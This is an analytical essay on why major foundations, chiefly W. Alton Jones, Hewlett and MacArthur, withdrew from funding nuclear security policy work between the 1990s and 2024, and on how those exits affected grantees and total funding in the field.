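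Onderco writes that Ford and W. Alton Jones both withdrew in the 1990s, but people who worked in the foundations place both withdrawals later. Benedict, then at MacArthur, wrote in 2004 that Ford had increased its funding for American advocacy and policy analysis in the mid-1990s, and listed Ford among the foundations that had been convening peace and security groups over the previous year. Wing confirmed that Ford eventually left but gave no date. Ford was not among the active funders that Carl Robichaud listed for Open Philanthropy in October 2014, so it probably left between 2004 and 2014.

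The clearest loss of the mid-1990s was the Rockefeller Foundation's cut, which Benedict put at about $1 million a year. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a separate foundation, kept funding the field and later helped pay for the Iran campaign.

The Carnegie Corporation stayed in the field but changed its focus. David Hamburg had designed its Avoiding Nuclear War programme around a crisis between two superpowers. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Carnegie's grantees turned to helping Russia and its neighbours secure the weapons they had inherited, the work that had led to the Nunn–Lugar Act. In 1994 Hamburg also set up the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, which he chaired with the former secretary of state Cyrus Vance. It studied civil wars and mass killing as well as wars between states. Vartan Gregorian, who succeeded Hamburg as president in 1997, kept a nuclear programme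 going.

### The loss of W. Alton Jones

The W. Alton Jones Foundation, built on an oil executive's fortune, left the field in 2000. According to Benedict, it had been giving $10–12 million a year, more than a quarter of the roughly $40 million she estimated for all peace and security funding. Its departure was the largest before 2014.

George Perkovich had run the W. Alton Jones Foundation's nuclear programme since 1990. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with George Perkovich* (2023), he said the foundation's family board wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, which he thought was rare. He often came up with projects himself and then asked people such as Michael Krepon whether they would take them on. He used to tell the board that they might not win, and then ask whether they wanted to live in a world where nobody was trying.

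A board like that more likely left because the family broke up the foundation than because it thought the danger had passed. In 2001 the family divided the endowment among several successors, including the Blue Moon Fund and the Oak Hill Fund, which had other interests.

At about the same time, the John Merck Fund, another family foundation, moved its money out of peace and security. Benedict gave no amount or reason. The Compton Foundation in California and the Skoll Global Threats Fund, created by the eBay executive Jeff Skoll, also appear in later lists of funders that left. Compton's exit is hard to date, and without a stated reason it doesn't help explain the others. Skoll was still funding the field at the end of 2014, so its departure belongs to a later period.

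Benedict thought the remaining foundations had made the shortage worse. Besides turning to project grants, they were pressing harder for results, so each grantee had to prove that it differed from its rivals. She argued that this gave even very small organisations a reason not to merge when money was short. She also thought the field had too few new leaders. Environmental and human rights groups seemed to attract the energetic people, and interest in arms control had faded with the Cold War.

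### Ted Turner's money and September 2001

In January 2001, soon after the Jones Foundation left, CNN founder Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Turner pledged $250 million over five years. Benedict put the initiative's initial funding at about $50 million a year, more than her estimate for the entire field before it. By 2003 that figure had halved. Much of Turner's fortune was in AOL Time Warner shares, which had lost most of their value.

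Little of this money replaced what the policy groups had lost. Benedict wrote that American policy groups received fewer grants than they had expected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative preferred to reduce the danger directly. In August 2002 it helped the American and Russian governments remove about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least one bomb, from a research institute near Belgrade. It did so by promising up to $5 million to clean up the spent fuel left behind. In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged $50 million through the organisation towards an international reserve of reactor fuel, intended to give countries less reason to enrich their own uranium.

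The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the public fear nuclear terrorism. Benedict noted that foundations finally had the public's attention but could not increase their budgets because share prices had fallen. MacArthur still announced an initiative to create permanent university posts in the United States, Russia, China and Europe for scientists working on security, and to place senior scientists as advisers in the State Department.

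Wing disliked the new emphasis. She told the Wilson Center that securing nuclear material was worthwhile but plainly in the American government's own interest, so the government should pay for it. She thought foundations should have been asking who already had the weapons, how many they had and what they planned to do with them. Her argument about where private money is scarce is fair, but in the Belgrade case private money paid for a part of the job that American agencies could not fund.

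### The 2007 revival and Hewlett's planned exit

In January 2007 two Republican former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and two Democrats, William Perry and Sam Nunn, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. Barack Obama took up the goal as a candidate and then as president. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, better known for its work on the federal debt, gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative $3 million in 2009 to help establish an institute for people who guard nuclear materials. In 2011 it added $1 million, partly for tracking infectious diseases.

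Hewlett opened its Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008 because it saw a chance of quick progress. When it closed the programme, it commissioned a review from the consultancy ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Over seven years Hewlett had made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, about $3.5 million a year. The Carnegie Endowment, Ploughshares and Stanford University received 44 percent of the money.

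ORS Impact credited Hewlett's programme with strengthening advocacy in a field where funders had mostly paid for research. Many of the people interviewed did not know that Hewlett's grants had allowed Ploughshares to coordinate the New START campaign. Hewlett and the Carnegie Endowment together helped persuade companies that sell nuclear power plants to adopt a code of conduct. Hewlett also paid to train people outside government to work on nuclear policy in Turkey and Brazil, where few did so.

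These findings come mostly from people connected to Hewlett. Of the 35 people interviewed, 15 were grantees and seven were Hewlett staff or advisers. The evaluators also chose not to judge the programme a success or failure, reasoning that policy can take decades to change and depends on events no foundation controls. *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) later defended that choice in a philanthropy journal. One co-author, David Shorr, had been a consulting programme officer at Hewlett.

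Hewlett planned its exit only in part. It had always meant the programme to be temporary, but it set no closing date at the start and extended the work in 2011. In 2014 it gave more grants to help grantees strengthen their organisations before its funding ended. It also joined MacArthur, Carnegie, Ploughshares and Skoll in starting what became N Square, a venture to bring new people and ideas into the field. According to N Square's *A New Kind of Initiative*, its funders saw the nuclear community as "small, siloed, and shrinking". Hewlett's grant record shows that in November 2014 it gave Ploughshares one year of extra money for the venture.

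Other funders knew much less about the plan. Hewlett's staff had spent years organising meetings at which foundations shared their strategies, yet Hewlett decided to leave without consulting them. The other funders told ORS Impact they felt "blindsided", and one said it would have helped to be involved before Hewlett decided to pull out completely. With earlier warning, they might have divided up the work Hewlett was dropping. The evaluators could not say who would continue the work in countries such as Turkey and Brazil. Robichaud's account suggests that nobody was likely to, because Carnegie's charter made it difficult to fund research abroad, MacArthur could but usually did not, and Ploughshares did not.

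Onderco attributes Hewlett's exit to a lack of measurable progress on policy. Two internal reviews done before the evaluation may have influenced the decision, but the evaluation itself can't have caused it, because Hewlett commissioned it while the programme was already closing. In 2012 Larry Kramer had succeeded Paul Brest, who was Hewlett's president when the programme began. In 2014 Hewlett launched a large new programme on political polarisation in the United States. Other funders understood that it wanted to pursue different priorities. The nuclear programme was designed to be temporary, which made it easy to stop, and slow progress gave the new president little reason to extend it again.

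Progress had slowed. Perkovich recalled that no leader of another nuclear power joined Obama after his 2009 Prague speech on a world without nuclear weapons. Russian and Chinese officials suspected that the United States, with the strongest conventional forces, would gain most from abolition. By the time Perkovich met Obama, the president seemed worn out from getting even a modest review of nuclear policy through his own government.

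### Which explanations fit

Optimism after the Cold War explains why foundations' programmes changed their subject better than it explains why foundations left. Ford was increasing some of its funding in the mid-1990s, when optimism was at its height. Asked when things had begun to go wrong, Wiseman named the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. The Jones Foundation left two years after those tests and a year after the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty. Optimism probably mattered more through its effect on the public. Robichaud said in 2014 that most Americans still wrongly believed the nuclear threat had ended with the Cold War, so a foundation that left risked little complaint from outside the field.

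Onderco gives nearly the opposite explanation, that Ford and Jones left because they saw few opportunities for private money to change policy. This is plausible for the years after the Senate's 1999 vote, and Onderco has worked in Ford's archives. But neither Wing nor Perkovich gave this reason in those interviews, and the family's decision to divide Jones's endowment is enough to explain its departure.

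Grant makers have always found it hard to show that they prevented a war. Krepon complained that people "measure success by what happens, not by what doesn't happen", although in this field a year without a nuclear explosion is the result that matters. Robichaud told the Wilson Center that nuclear grants are hard to evaluate because they affect policy only indirectly. Onderco told Wing that a grant officer at another foundation had given away about $70 million in twelve years and did not think it had made much difference.

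Proving results was just as hard in 1984, when foundations were entering the field, so that alone cannot explain why they later left. But foundations began to want more proof. At Ford in the early 1990s, Wiseman's colleagues began to ask for workshops and quick policy reports instead of a book years later. Benedict noticed stronger demands for results in 2004, and Wing said that philanthropy became obsessed with measuring impact shortly after she left it. Hewlett then set more than 100 policy targets for a programme of $3.5 million a year. Its staff judged that over 80 percent of the grants had met their targets, but grantees who wanted another grant had little reason to report failure. Hewlett also kept the test-ban treaty as a target after some interviewees thought the chance had passed. The demand for measurable results therefore had little to do with the departures around 2000 but mattered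 more by 2014.

Changes of leadership do not consistently explain why funders left. Carnegie stayed under a new president, while Rockefeller cut back under Peter Goldmark, who had been in charge since 1988. Hewlett fits the explanation better because its programme ended when its president changed, but that programme was always meant to be temporary.

A change in how foundations gave money made it easier for them to leave. They had once given universities endowments, which keep paying out after the donor has gone. In the early 1990s, Wiseman said, Ford and others moved to project grants, partly so that grantees would stop assuming the money would continue forever. When a project ended, the foundation could leave without breaking a promise. Ford also disliked being anyone's only funder, and Wiseman's first question about a proposal was who else was paying. This protected grantees while there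 were five or six large foundations to ask, but each departure left fewer to share the cost.

### A steady fall or a series of waves

Money came and went several times between 1990 and 2014. The table gives annual amounts unless it states otherwise.

| Period | Money leaving or shrinking | Money arriving or growing |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Rockefeller, about $1 million | Ford, for American advocacy and policy analysis |
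| 2000–01 | W. Alton Jones, $10–12 million; John Merck, sum unknown | Nuclear Threat Initiative, about $50 million |
| 2002–03 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, down to about $25 million | MacArthur's science initiative |
| 2004–14 | Ford, date and sum unknown | Hewlett, about $3.5 million from 2008; Peterson, $4 million in all, 2009–11 |
| 2014 | Hewlett | N Square, sum unknown |

Total private funding followed a different path from the grants that independent groups could apply for. If the rest of the field had stayed level, the loss of Jones and the arrival of the Nuclear Threat Initiative would have raised the total from about $40 million in 2000 to more than $50 million in 2003. Over the same years, university centres and Washington policy organisations lost one of their largest funders and gained little. Their funding appears to have declined, then partly recovered after 2007.

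The figures are too rough to measure that decline. Benedict's $40 million for 2000 was one grant maker's estimate and covered peace and security in general. Robichaud's total of about $25 million for the three main grant makers in 2014 was also an estimate but covered only nuclear issues. The second figure is almost 40 percent lower, and lower still after inflation, but part of that gap comes from the difference in what they counted. The record does establish which large funders left, and that no grant maker of comparable size replaced Jones or Ford.

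By October 2014 the field depended on Carnegie and MacArthur, which gave about four-fifths of the money from the three main grant makers. Ploughshares gave the rest. The Stanton Foundation paid for fellowships and professorships, and a few smaller foundations supported particular projects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent most of its $18 million budget on its own operations. Ploughshares was itself vulnerable when other funders left, since Hewlett alone had given it $3.3 million in seven years.

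## Why MacArthur decided to leave

Hewlett meant its nuclear programme to be temporary. MacArthur, by contrast, had been making nuclear grants since 1984. At the end of 2020 it decided to stop, citing the goals of a strategy that its board had approved only five years earlier.

### The Big Bets

Julia Stasch, who had run MacArthur's American programmes, became its president in March 2015. She succeeded Robert Gallucci, a diplomat who had negotiated with North Korea over its nuclear programme. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Inside MacArthur's Rapid Strategic Shift to Big Bets* (2016), she announced a new way of giving money within six months.

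Stasch (2015), in *Time for Change*, wrote that MacArthur would now work mainly through programmes that were larger, limited in time or built around a specific objective, with "less emphasis on program areas with an indefinite lifespan". She called the new programmes big bets, and the first two addressed American jails and climate change. To make room, she ended the foundation's work on juvenile justice, housing and reproductive health, among other fields. The MacArthur Fellows, journalism and grants in Chicago remained as lasting commitments.

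Ford was also narrowing its list of causes that year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacArthur and Ford Foundations Diverge on Strategy*. But its president, Darren Walker, wanted "durable" institutions and promised them more general operating support, while MacArthur would fund any one subject only for a limited time.

Stasch also said a foundation should leave a field when it had achieved its goals, its moment of greatest influence had passed, other donors had arrived, or the money could do more good elsewhere. In every case she wanted to leave the field stronger than MacArthur had found it. She added that higher ambitions would require "a greater tolerance for risk and failure".

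In August 2015 she was still considering a nuclear bet. The board approved one, called Nuclear Challenges, that December. MacArthur had supported the field for three decades, but Nuclear Challenges was set to end, unlike the International Peace and Security programme it grew out of. Grantees benefited at first. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, MacArthur's nuclear grants rose to around $20 million a year. That was about twice what Carl Robichaud had estimated for 2014.

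### From grants to an agreement by 2030

Nuclear weapons require highly enriched uranium or plutonium. By 2015 governments had given up most of their Cold War weapons but had not cut their stocks of these materials to match. The MacArthur Foundation estimated that the stocks could supply tens of thousands more weapons. It wanted governments to stop producing the materials and get rid of what they had.

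This was very ambitious, but it seemed less strange in 2015 than it does now. President Obama had been holding Nuclear Security Summits since 2010, and many countries had reduced or given up their stocks of nuclear material as a result.

ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), the main evaluation of MacArthur's strategy, describes the foundation's theory of change. Grants would pay for policy research, dialogue between rival states, and new people and skills. Officials would then know more about the problem, adopt some of the ideas and keep talking to one another. By 2025 this would help produce a stable "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits of restraint that govern nuclear weapons and nuclear power. With the regime stable, governments would negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

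The theory depended on the United States electing a sympathetic president in 2020. Its designers assumed that reaching stability by 2025 would take that president's whole term.

MacArthur divided the money into five sets of grants, which covered the United States; Iran and North Korea; disputes between countries with and without nuclear weapons; allies that might build their own; and the worldwide production and storage of nuclear material. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. The earliest grants came before the board's vote, but staff counted them because they served the same purpose.

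Donald Trump won the presidency eleven months after the board approved the strategy. In September 2017 the board responded by putting more money into protecting the regime. It largely kept the five sets of grants and the expected results, although staff now expected mostly to slow a decline.

### How ORS Impact judged the strategy

In November 2017, MacArthur hired ORS Impact, the consultancy that had reviewed Hewlett's nuclear programme. The evaluators asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030, meaning that it made them clearly likely. They also asked whether the theory of change was sound and whether conditions in the world still allowed for progress.

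The evaluators collected their evidence between May 2019 and June 2020, mostly through 146 interviews: 87 with grantees, 14 with congressional fellows whose programme MacArthur funded, 21 with officials and 24 with outside experts (MacArthur Foundation, 2021, methods annex). About seven in ten interviews were therefore with people who benefited from the grants, and the evaluators found the officials mainly through grantees. According to the annex, people hoping for more money might exaggerate their influence. Such exaggeration would have made the programme look better, so the evaluators' discouraging conclusion is easier to believe.

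The evaluation also had more worrying gaps. The evaluators interviewed no officials from outside the United States and Europe, although the strategy depended on decisions in Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang. Fewer than five grantees worked on relations with Russia, and the evaluators had to exclude two of them because MacArthur's rules forbade contact with organisations based there. Only 53 of 118 grantees answered the survey questions about long-term goals.

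The evaluators had more data on Congress. One subcontractor analysed what members posted on more than 700 Twitter accounts from 2016 to 2019, and another scored their votes and co-sponsorships on nuclear bills over six Congresses.

ORS Impact classified progress as "palliative" if it slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if it kept things from getting worse, and "transformative" if it improved them. It found plenty of palliative progress.

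| Set of grants | What the grants paid for | What ORS Impact found |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advice and fellows for Congress, meetings with Russians, research on surplus material | Some useful decisions on material; few committed members of Congress; worse relations with Russia |
| Iran and North Korea | Unofficial dialogue, advice to diplomats | Contacts survived, but official diplomacy stalled |
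| Countries with and without nuclear weapons | Meetings around Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | Franker discussion, no renewed commitments |
| Allies that might build weapons | Research and advice, especially on civilian plutonium | Japan said it would reduce its plutonium; only three grantees worked on weapons |
| Worldwide production and storage | Draft treaties, methods for safer storage | A trial in Finland of a way to track nuclear waste; no treaty negotiations |

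The best results came from narrow technical disputes. For years grantees had opposed a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. They argued that it was risky and that burying the plutonium would be better. The government closed the project in 2018, and officials confirmed that outside experts had influenced the debate. But the plant's projected cost had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which gave it other opponents, so it is hard to say how much credit the grantees deserve. The government has since chosen the same site to make plutonium cores for bombs.

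Grantees also persuaded Congress to fund research on whether submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons. The funding began in 2016 at $5 million a year and doubled in 2019. Grantees saw that Japan's nuclear agreement with the United States would come up for renegotiation in 2018, and they pressed both governments to use the opportunity. That year the Japanese government publicly acknowledged that it needed to reduce its plutonium stock, and its atomic energy commission adopted some of a grantee's recommendations.

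The grants for Congress show how hard it was to measure MacArthur's influence. MacArthur had paid for 18 fellowships, mostly in the offices of members of both parties. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the most recent Senate. The evaluators warned that they could not tell whether the fellows were the reason. Senators who already cared about nuclear policy were surely more likely to ask for a fellow.

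None of this produced a stable regime. The evaluators used four measures of stability. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons, and the number of weapons had not risen much, but the evaluators could not connect either fact to the grants. The results on the other two measures were bad. The United States had left the Iran deal, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty, which allowed observation flights, and leaders plainly regarded the regime as unstable.

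The world's stock of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, a change smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The plutonium stock rose from 505 to 520 tonnes. Grantees had helped draft a treaty to ban new production years earlier, but governments had still not begun to negotiate one. ORS Impact concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless global conditions became more favourable and MacArthur changed its approach. It saw no path to the 2030 agreement either.

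The evaluators offered several possible reasons. The political climate had turned against the strategy, but the theory behind it might also have been weak. The strategy relied on persuading officials in private, and experts rarely had access to the heads of government who made the largest decisions. MacArthur had funded almost no public campaigning because it expected campaigns to be expensive and their results uncertain.

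Several grantees also knew little about the strategy they were supposed to be carrying out together, or its goals, when they received their money. MacArthur did not explain the theory to them properly until September 2019. Some confusion lasted, and in the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, a grantee described 2025 as the date for eliminating the material itself. The evaluation could therefore show that MacArthur's plan was not working, but it was a poor test of what the same organisations might have done with a plan they understood.

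ORS Impact did not recommend leaving the field. It suggested defining a stable regime more clearly, coordinating grantees better and adding some public campaigning, ideally before "the next period of work". When the MacArthur Foundation published the evaluation, it said the work was "not intended as an assessment of the wider nuclear field nor grantees' efforts" and warned that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report".

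### The decision at the end of 2020

At the start of 2021, MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater prepared readers for the foundation's departure in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. They wrote that grantees were having "a deep and critical impact" but that the strategy could succeed only in the right political conditions. They promised to support the field in a different way over the next few years but didn't mention that MacArthur would then stop.

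The foundation announced its exit in February, along with a final $30 million in grants. A year later Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater again explained that it had decided to leave because they had seen no way to reach the strategy's goals in the time allowed. They wrote that telling old colleagues had been "extraordinarily difficult".

The wider public learned of the decision later and in less detail. In *'A big blow'*, published in Politico that summer, Bender (2021) reported that it had come to light in June "with little explanation". Gallucci told him the decision was "unwise and profoundly regrettable".

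### Testing the explanations

MacArthur was right at the end of 2020 that its goal, the 2030 agreement, was unlikely to be reached. No government has opened talks on eliminating weapons-usable material, Russia has invaded Ukraine, and New START has expired.

The time limit on MacArthur's Big Bets explains less about its exit from the nuclear field than the foundation implied. In *Changing with the World Around Us*, John Palfrey, who became president in September 2019, described the closing dates of all four bets as "planned endpoints" and wrote that each bet had been "time-limited from its outset". The nuclear bet was the first to close, in 2023, two years before its own first deadline. The criminal justice bet ran until 2025, and Palfrey gave the climate bet until 2026. The bets were certainly designed to be time-limited, but it is hard to believe that anyone planned in 2015 to end the nuclear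 one before its results were due.

Stasch's reasons for leaving a field do not fit the nuclear exit well. MacArthur had not achieved its goal, and no large donor had arrived to replace it. MacArthur could have argued that the moment of greatest influence had passed, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. The second argument is more plausible, but in its public explanations MacArthur judged the nuclear grants by their own goals, not by what the same money might do for the climate or for prisoners.

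Politics explains the strategy's failure better than it explains the exit. Chang and colleagues blamed the Trump administration for making it "impossible to reduce nuclear risk in recent years" by withdrawing from the Iran deal and two other agreements and refusing to renew New START. This overstates the case, since the South Carolina plant closed and Japan changed its position midway through that administration. The board had also faced the same problem in 2017 and responded with more money.

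The timing is even odder, because MacArthur had built its schedule around a sympathetic president taking office in 2021, and one did. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START within weeks of Biden's inauguration, which removed one of the dangers the evaluators had listed only months before. Chang and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that Biden's election was "likely not enough to make substantial strides" in the time left, and they have been right about the goal itself. Even so, MacArthur had spent three years trying to preserve the treaties until the 2020 election, then decided to leave within weeks of it.

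The change of president from Gallucci to Stasch probably mattered more to MacArthur's decision than Palfrey's later arrival. Palfrey had been in office for a little over a year when MacArthur decided, and Hewlett had also closed its programme after a change of leadership. But Palfrey inherited the Big Bets, the evaluators and a midpoint review that every bet had to undergo, and he let the other three bets continue. Stasch's model gave the board a natural occasion to stop, whereas under an open-ended programme a bad review would have led to an argument about what to fund next.

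Public indifference alone can't explain why MacArthur changed its mind in 2020, because Robichaud had complained of it in 2014, before the bet began. ORS Impact found that nuclear subjects made up less than 1 percent of what members of Congress said in public. The number of members who often discussed them grew from 17 in 2016 to 27 in 2019, though most of them opposed the policies MacArthur favoured. Indifference did make leaving easier, as it had for earlier funders.

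### Why leave the whole field?

Daryl Kimball, who ran the Arms Control Association, told Bender he was puzzled that MacArthur had not changed its strategy instead of leaving. Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said in an online discussion that the field had been small and fragile even before MacArthur withdrew. She said the foundation could have updated its bet or chosen a more promising one, and complained that it had never explained why it gave up nuclear grants altogether. Both organisations received MacArthur money, although the grants were a small part of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's budget.

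Their objection is sound. Everything MacArthur published about the evaluation concerns one plan to reach a specific agreement by a set year. MacArthur could have dropped that goal and kept a smaller programme for research, training and dialogue, which it had funded for thirty years without making an end to plutonium production its goal. The final grants show that it could imagine such a programme. Chang and colleagues described them as having "less focus on discrete policy outcomes" and more on strengthening the field. The grants also included some of the evaluators' recommendations, such as attracting new people and questioning deterrence theory.

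MacArthur probably left because of how it had organised itself. Once it had moved its nuclear work into a Big Bet, it had no other programme for that work, so ending the bet meant leaving the field. Palfrey wrote that MacArthur would not revive old programmes but might develop new work on persistent dangers, including nuclear risk. His statement leaves room for a return but does not explain why the foundation had to leave first.

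This is an inference from the sequence of events. The MacArthur Foundation described the evaluation as "one of several inputs" to the review, so the board may have had reasons it has not published.

### Judging grants by rare successes

A deeper disagreement is over whether a foundation could learn much from five years of grants. Work on nuclear policy may achieve little for a decade and then matter enormously, as the Harvard study did in November 1991. Some grant makers accept that most of their grants will fail because a few may succeed enough to make up for the rest, an approach they call hits-based giving.

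Matthew Bunn, who directs Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, gave Bender two later examples of such successes. One was an effort begun under George W. Bush to remove bomb-grade uranium from vulnerable reactors around the world. The other was the New START treaty, which Bunn thought the Senate might not have approved without the outside experts MacArthur supported.

He had a financial interest in the argument, because MacArthur provided more than half his project's funding. New START also passed with six votes to spare. Even if outside experts deserve the credit for both successes and for the Nunn–Lugar programme, that would be three large successes in the 37 years from 1984 to 2020, or about one every twelve years.

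If the chance of a success is the same every year, a field with this record would go five years without one about two-thirds of the time:

(1 − 3/37)⁵ ≈ 0.66

Someone who first thought the grants were as likely to work as to be useless should still put the chance that they worked at about 40 percent after five years without results. These numbers are only illustrative, since the chance of success surely changes with politics, but they show that five years is too short to reveal much about whether such grants work.

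However, a foundation that accepted this argument without limits could fund useless work for a generation without finding out. On these assumptions, it would take about 26 years without a success for that confidence to fall below 10 percent. Reported successes would not settle the matter either, because most of the people who vouch for them received the money. Stasch's demand for goals and dates was a reasonable response. MacArthur had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the field before 2015, and its trustees were entitled to ask what another hundred million had achieved.

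The weakness was the choice of goal. A worldwide agreement by 2030 depended on governments that no grantee could sway, so the failure to reach one was better evidence of American and Russian policy than of how well the grants worked. A fairer test would be whether grantees were ready when an opportunity came and whether officials used their work. ORS Impact, which collected evidence on these questions, found that grantees used such opportunities when governments were already considering a decision, but could seldom create them or make them last.

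By that standard, the grants did reasonably well on plutonium and submarine fuel and poorly on Russia, Iran and North Korea. A foundation could have concluded from this that it should keep funding experts until the next opportunity, much as Carnegie had done before 1991, or that outside experts had too little influence to justify $20 million a year. MacArthur's evaluation could not show which conclusion was right, because it did not compare the field with one that went without the money.

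## What the exit did to grantees and to total funding

The MacArthur Foundation kept making nuclear grants for about eighteen months after it decided to leave the field. By its own count, this last round, which it called the capstone, included 52 grants totaling $30 million and ran from 2021 to 2024. According to Kalionzes and Schlater, staff made the last grant decisions in June 2022, the last payments were due at the end of 2023, and every project was to end by mid-2024.

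Grantees were grateful for the notice, but their money began to shrink at once. The capstone came to about $10 million a year over three years, down from the $15–20 million a year MacArthur had been giving. MacArthur also set aside only about half of the capstone to keep established organisations going.

### Where the last $30 million went

MacArthur again hired ORS Impact to evaluate the grants. The amounts and ratings below come from the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

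| Aim | What the grants paid for | Grantees | Amount | ORS Impact's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bringing new people and organisations into the field | 13 | $5.5 million | Mixed progress |
| Innovate | Research that challenges deterrence theory | 5 | $4.3 million | Some progress |
| Lead | Work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power to slow climate change | 5 | $3.1 million | Some progress |
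| Preserve | Flexible support for the field's main organisations | 10 | $12.8 million | Good progress |

The Preserve grants went to well-known organizations. The first six included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Stimson Center and Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, which also received an Innovate grant. The MacArthur Foundation announced the second round in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*. Preserve grants in that round went to the Arms Control Association, the International Crisis Group, N Square and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

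Many other grantees got little or nothing. MacArthur's first round, worth $21.3 million, included $2.6 million in final grants to about a dozen organisations outside the four aims, averaging a little over $200,000 each. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* counts 94 organisations that received money from the nuclear programme, including the capstone. The capstone made only 52 grants, so at least 42 of those organisations received none. Some had probably stopped receiving grants earlier for other reasons.

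### What the capstone evaluation found

ORS Impact interviewed 68 people in 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024. Of these interviews, 32 were with grantees and 30 were with outside experts and funders. The Big Bet evaluation had relied more heavily on grantees. The evaluators also read grant reports and counted publications and events. They scored each aim on a four-point scale on which "mixed progress" ranks above "some progress".

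"Good progress" is a generous rating for the Preserve grants. All ten organisations had tried to raise money elsewhere, but fewer than half had secured any replacement funding. Most worried about keeping up their current work. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple felt confident, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis.

The replacement money they found may also make the field seem to have coped better than it did. If one of the ten won a Carnegie Corporation grant that would otherwise have gone to another arms control group, the first group was better off but the field had no more money than before. ORS Impact did not try to estimate how much of the replacement funding was new to the field.

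The Cultivate grants brought in young people, women and people of colour, some of whom went on to publish articles, speak at events or take staff jobs. The grantees also had 63 policies for hiring and including a wider range of people, 33 of which they started during the capstone. But a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur was helping people start careers in nuclear policy while withdrawing money that might later have paid their salaries.

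Two years was too short for much new research on deterrence. Grantees and experts told ORS Impact that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed, while American policy was moving towards a larger arsenal. The Lead grantees got supporters of nuclear power and nonproliferation specialists talking to one another, but the two groups still distrusted each other. Some interviewees thought the field might need a shake-up.

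ORS Impact finished its interviews about when the last projects ended, so it could not observe what happened after the funding stopped. It also excluded about $4 million in grants outside the four aims, which probably went to many of the organisations MacArthur was dropping. It therefore studied the grantees MacArthur had done most to protect.

MacArthur's own staff drew the lesson that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and avoid ambiguity about it. Inside Philanthropy reported that MacArthur had emailed grantees about the exit in February 2021, but John Tierney, whose organisation lost its largest grant, wrote that he had heard in late spring.

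### How one exit spreads through a field

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) compared MacArthur to a keystone species, one that so many others depend on that its loss changes the whole habitat. Alexandra Toma led the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of grant makers that keeps a database of grants with Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, funded her work with a small grant because the analysis might help other donors make better decisions (Founders Pledge, *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*).

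Toma mapped funders and the organisations they supported between 2014 and 2020. MacArthur and Carnegie were among the largest funders on the map. MacArthur gave significant support to some of the biggest organisations, but also supported several that had few other major funders.

The damage from a funder's exit depends on how its grants were distributed as well as on its share of total funding. Suppose ten groups have budgets of $1 million each and one foundation supplies $3 million of the $10 million. If it gives each group $300,000, its exit cuts every budget by 30 percent, and the groups may cancel projects and leave posts empty. If it pays the entire budget of three groups, those three close and the other seven lose nothing. MacArthur's grants followed both patterns to some extent.

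Larger organisations are likely to cut projects before core staff, since an organisation without a director or a fundraiser can't recover. Toma warned new donors that even groups that could "keep the lights on" with other funders' money might drop promising programmes. A specialist hired for one project may lose their job even if the employer survives, and a list of closures won't include that loss.

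The Carnegie Corporation still funded many of these organisations. Its 2023 grants for peace and security included $550,000 to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and $1.3 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 2022 it gave Middlebury College, which runs the Monterey institute, two grants worth $1.94 million, though the grant list does not give their purposes. When MacArthur left, its former grantees had to ask Carnegie and a few smaller foundations for more money at about the same time.

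*Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle 2025) described the result as a "funding crisis" in which organisations compete for limited resources instead of expanding their influence. It traced the crisis back through several earlier funders' departures, so MacArthur's exit made an old problem worse. Persbo and Seyle work for PAX sapiens, which makes grants in the field and wants other donors to join it.

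Toma, who had closed an organisation herself, wrote that some funders keep a favoured grantee on "philanthropic life-support", with too little money to do good work, and that some groups might do better to merge or close. Her argument is reasonable, but a funder's exit is a poor way to choose which groups close. Groups with small reserves and few donors run out of money first, and they may be doing better work than the survivors.

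### A grantee that lost its largest grant

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is a small research and education group in Washington. In July 2021 Tierney, a former congressman who runs the Center, sent supporters an appeal headed "A big blow". MacArthur was ending the Center's largest grant, which provided $335,000 a year, or 28 percent of its budget of about $1.2 million. Tierney also expected the Center to suffer indirectly, because so many of its partner organisations were losing money.

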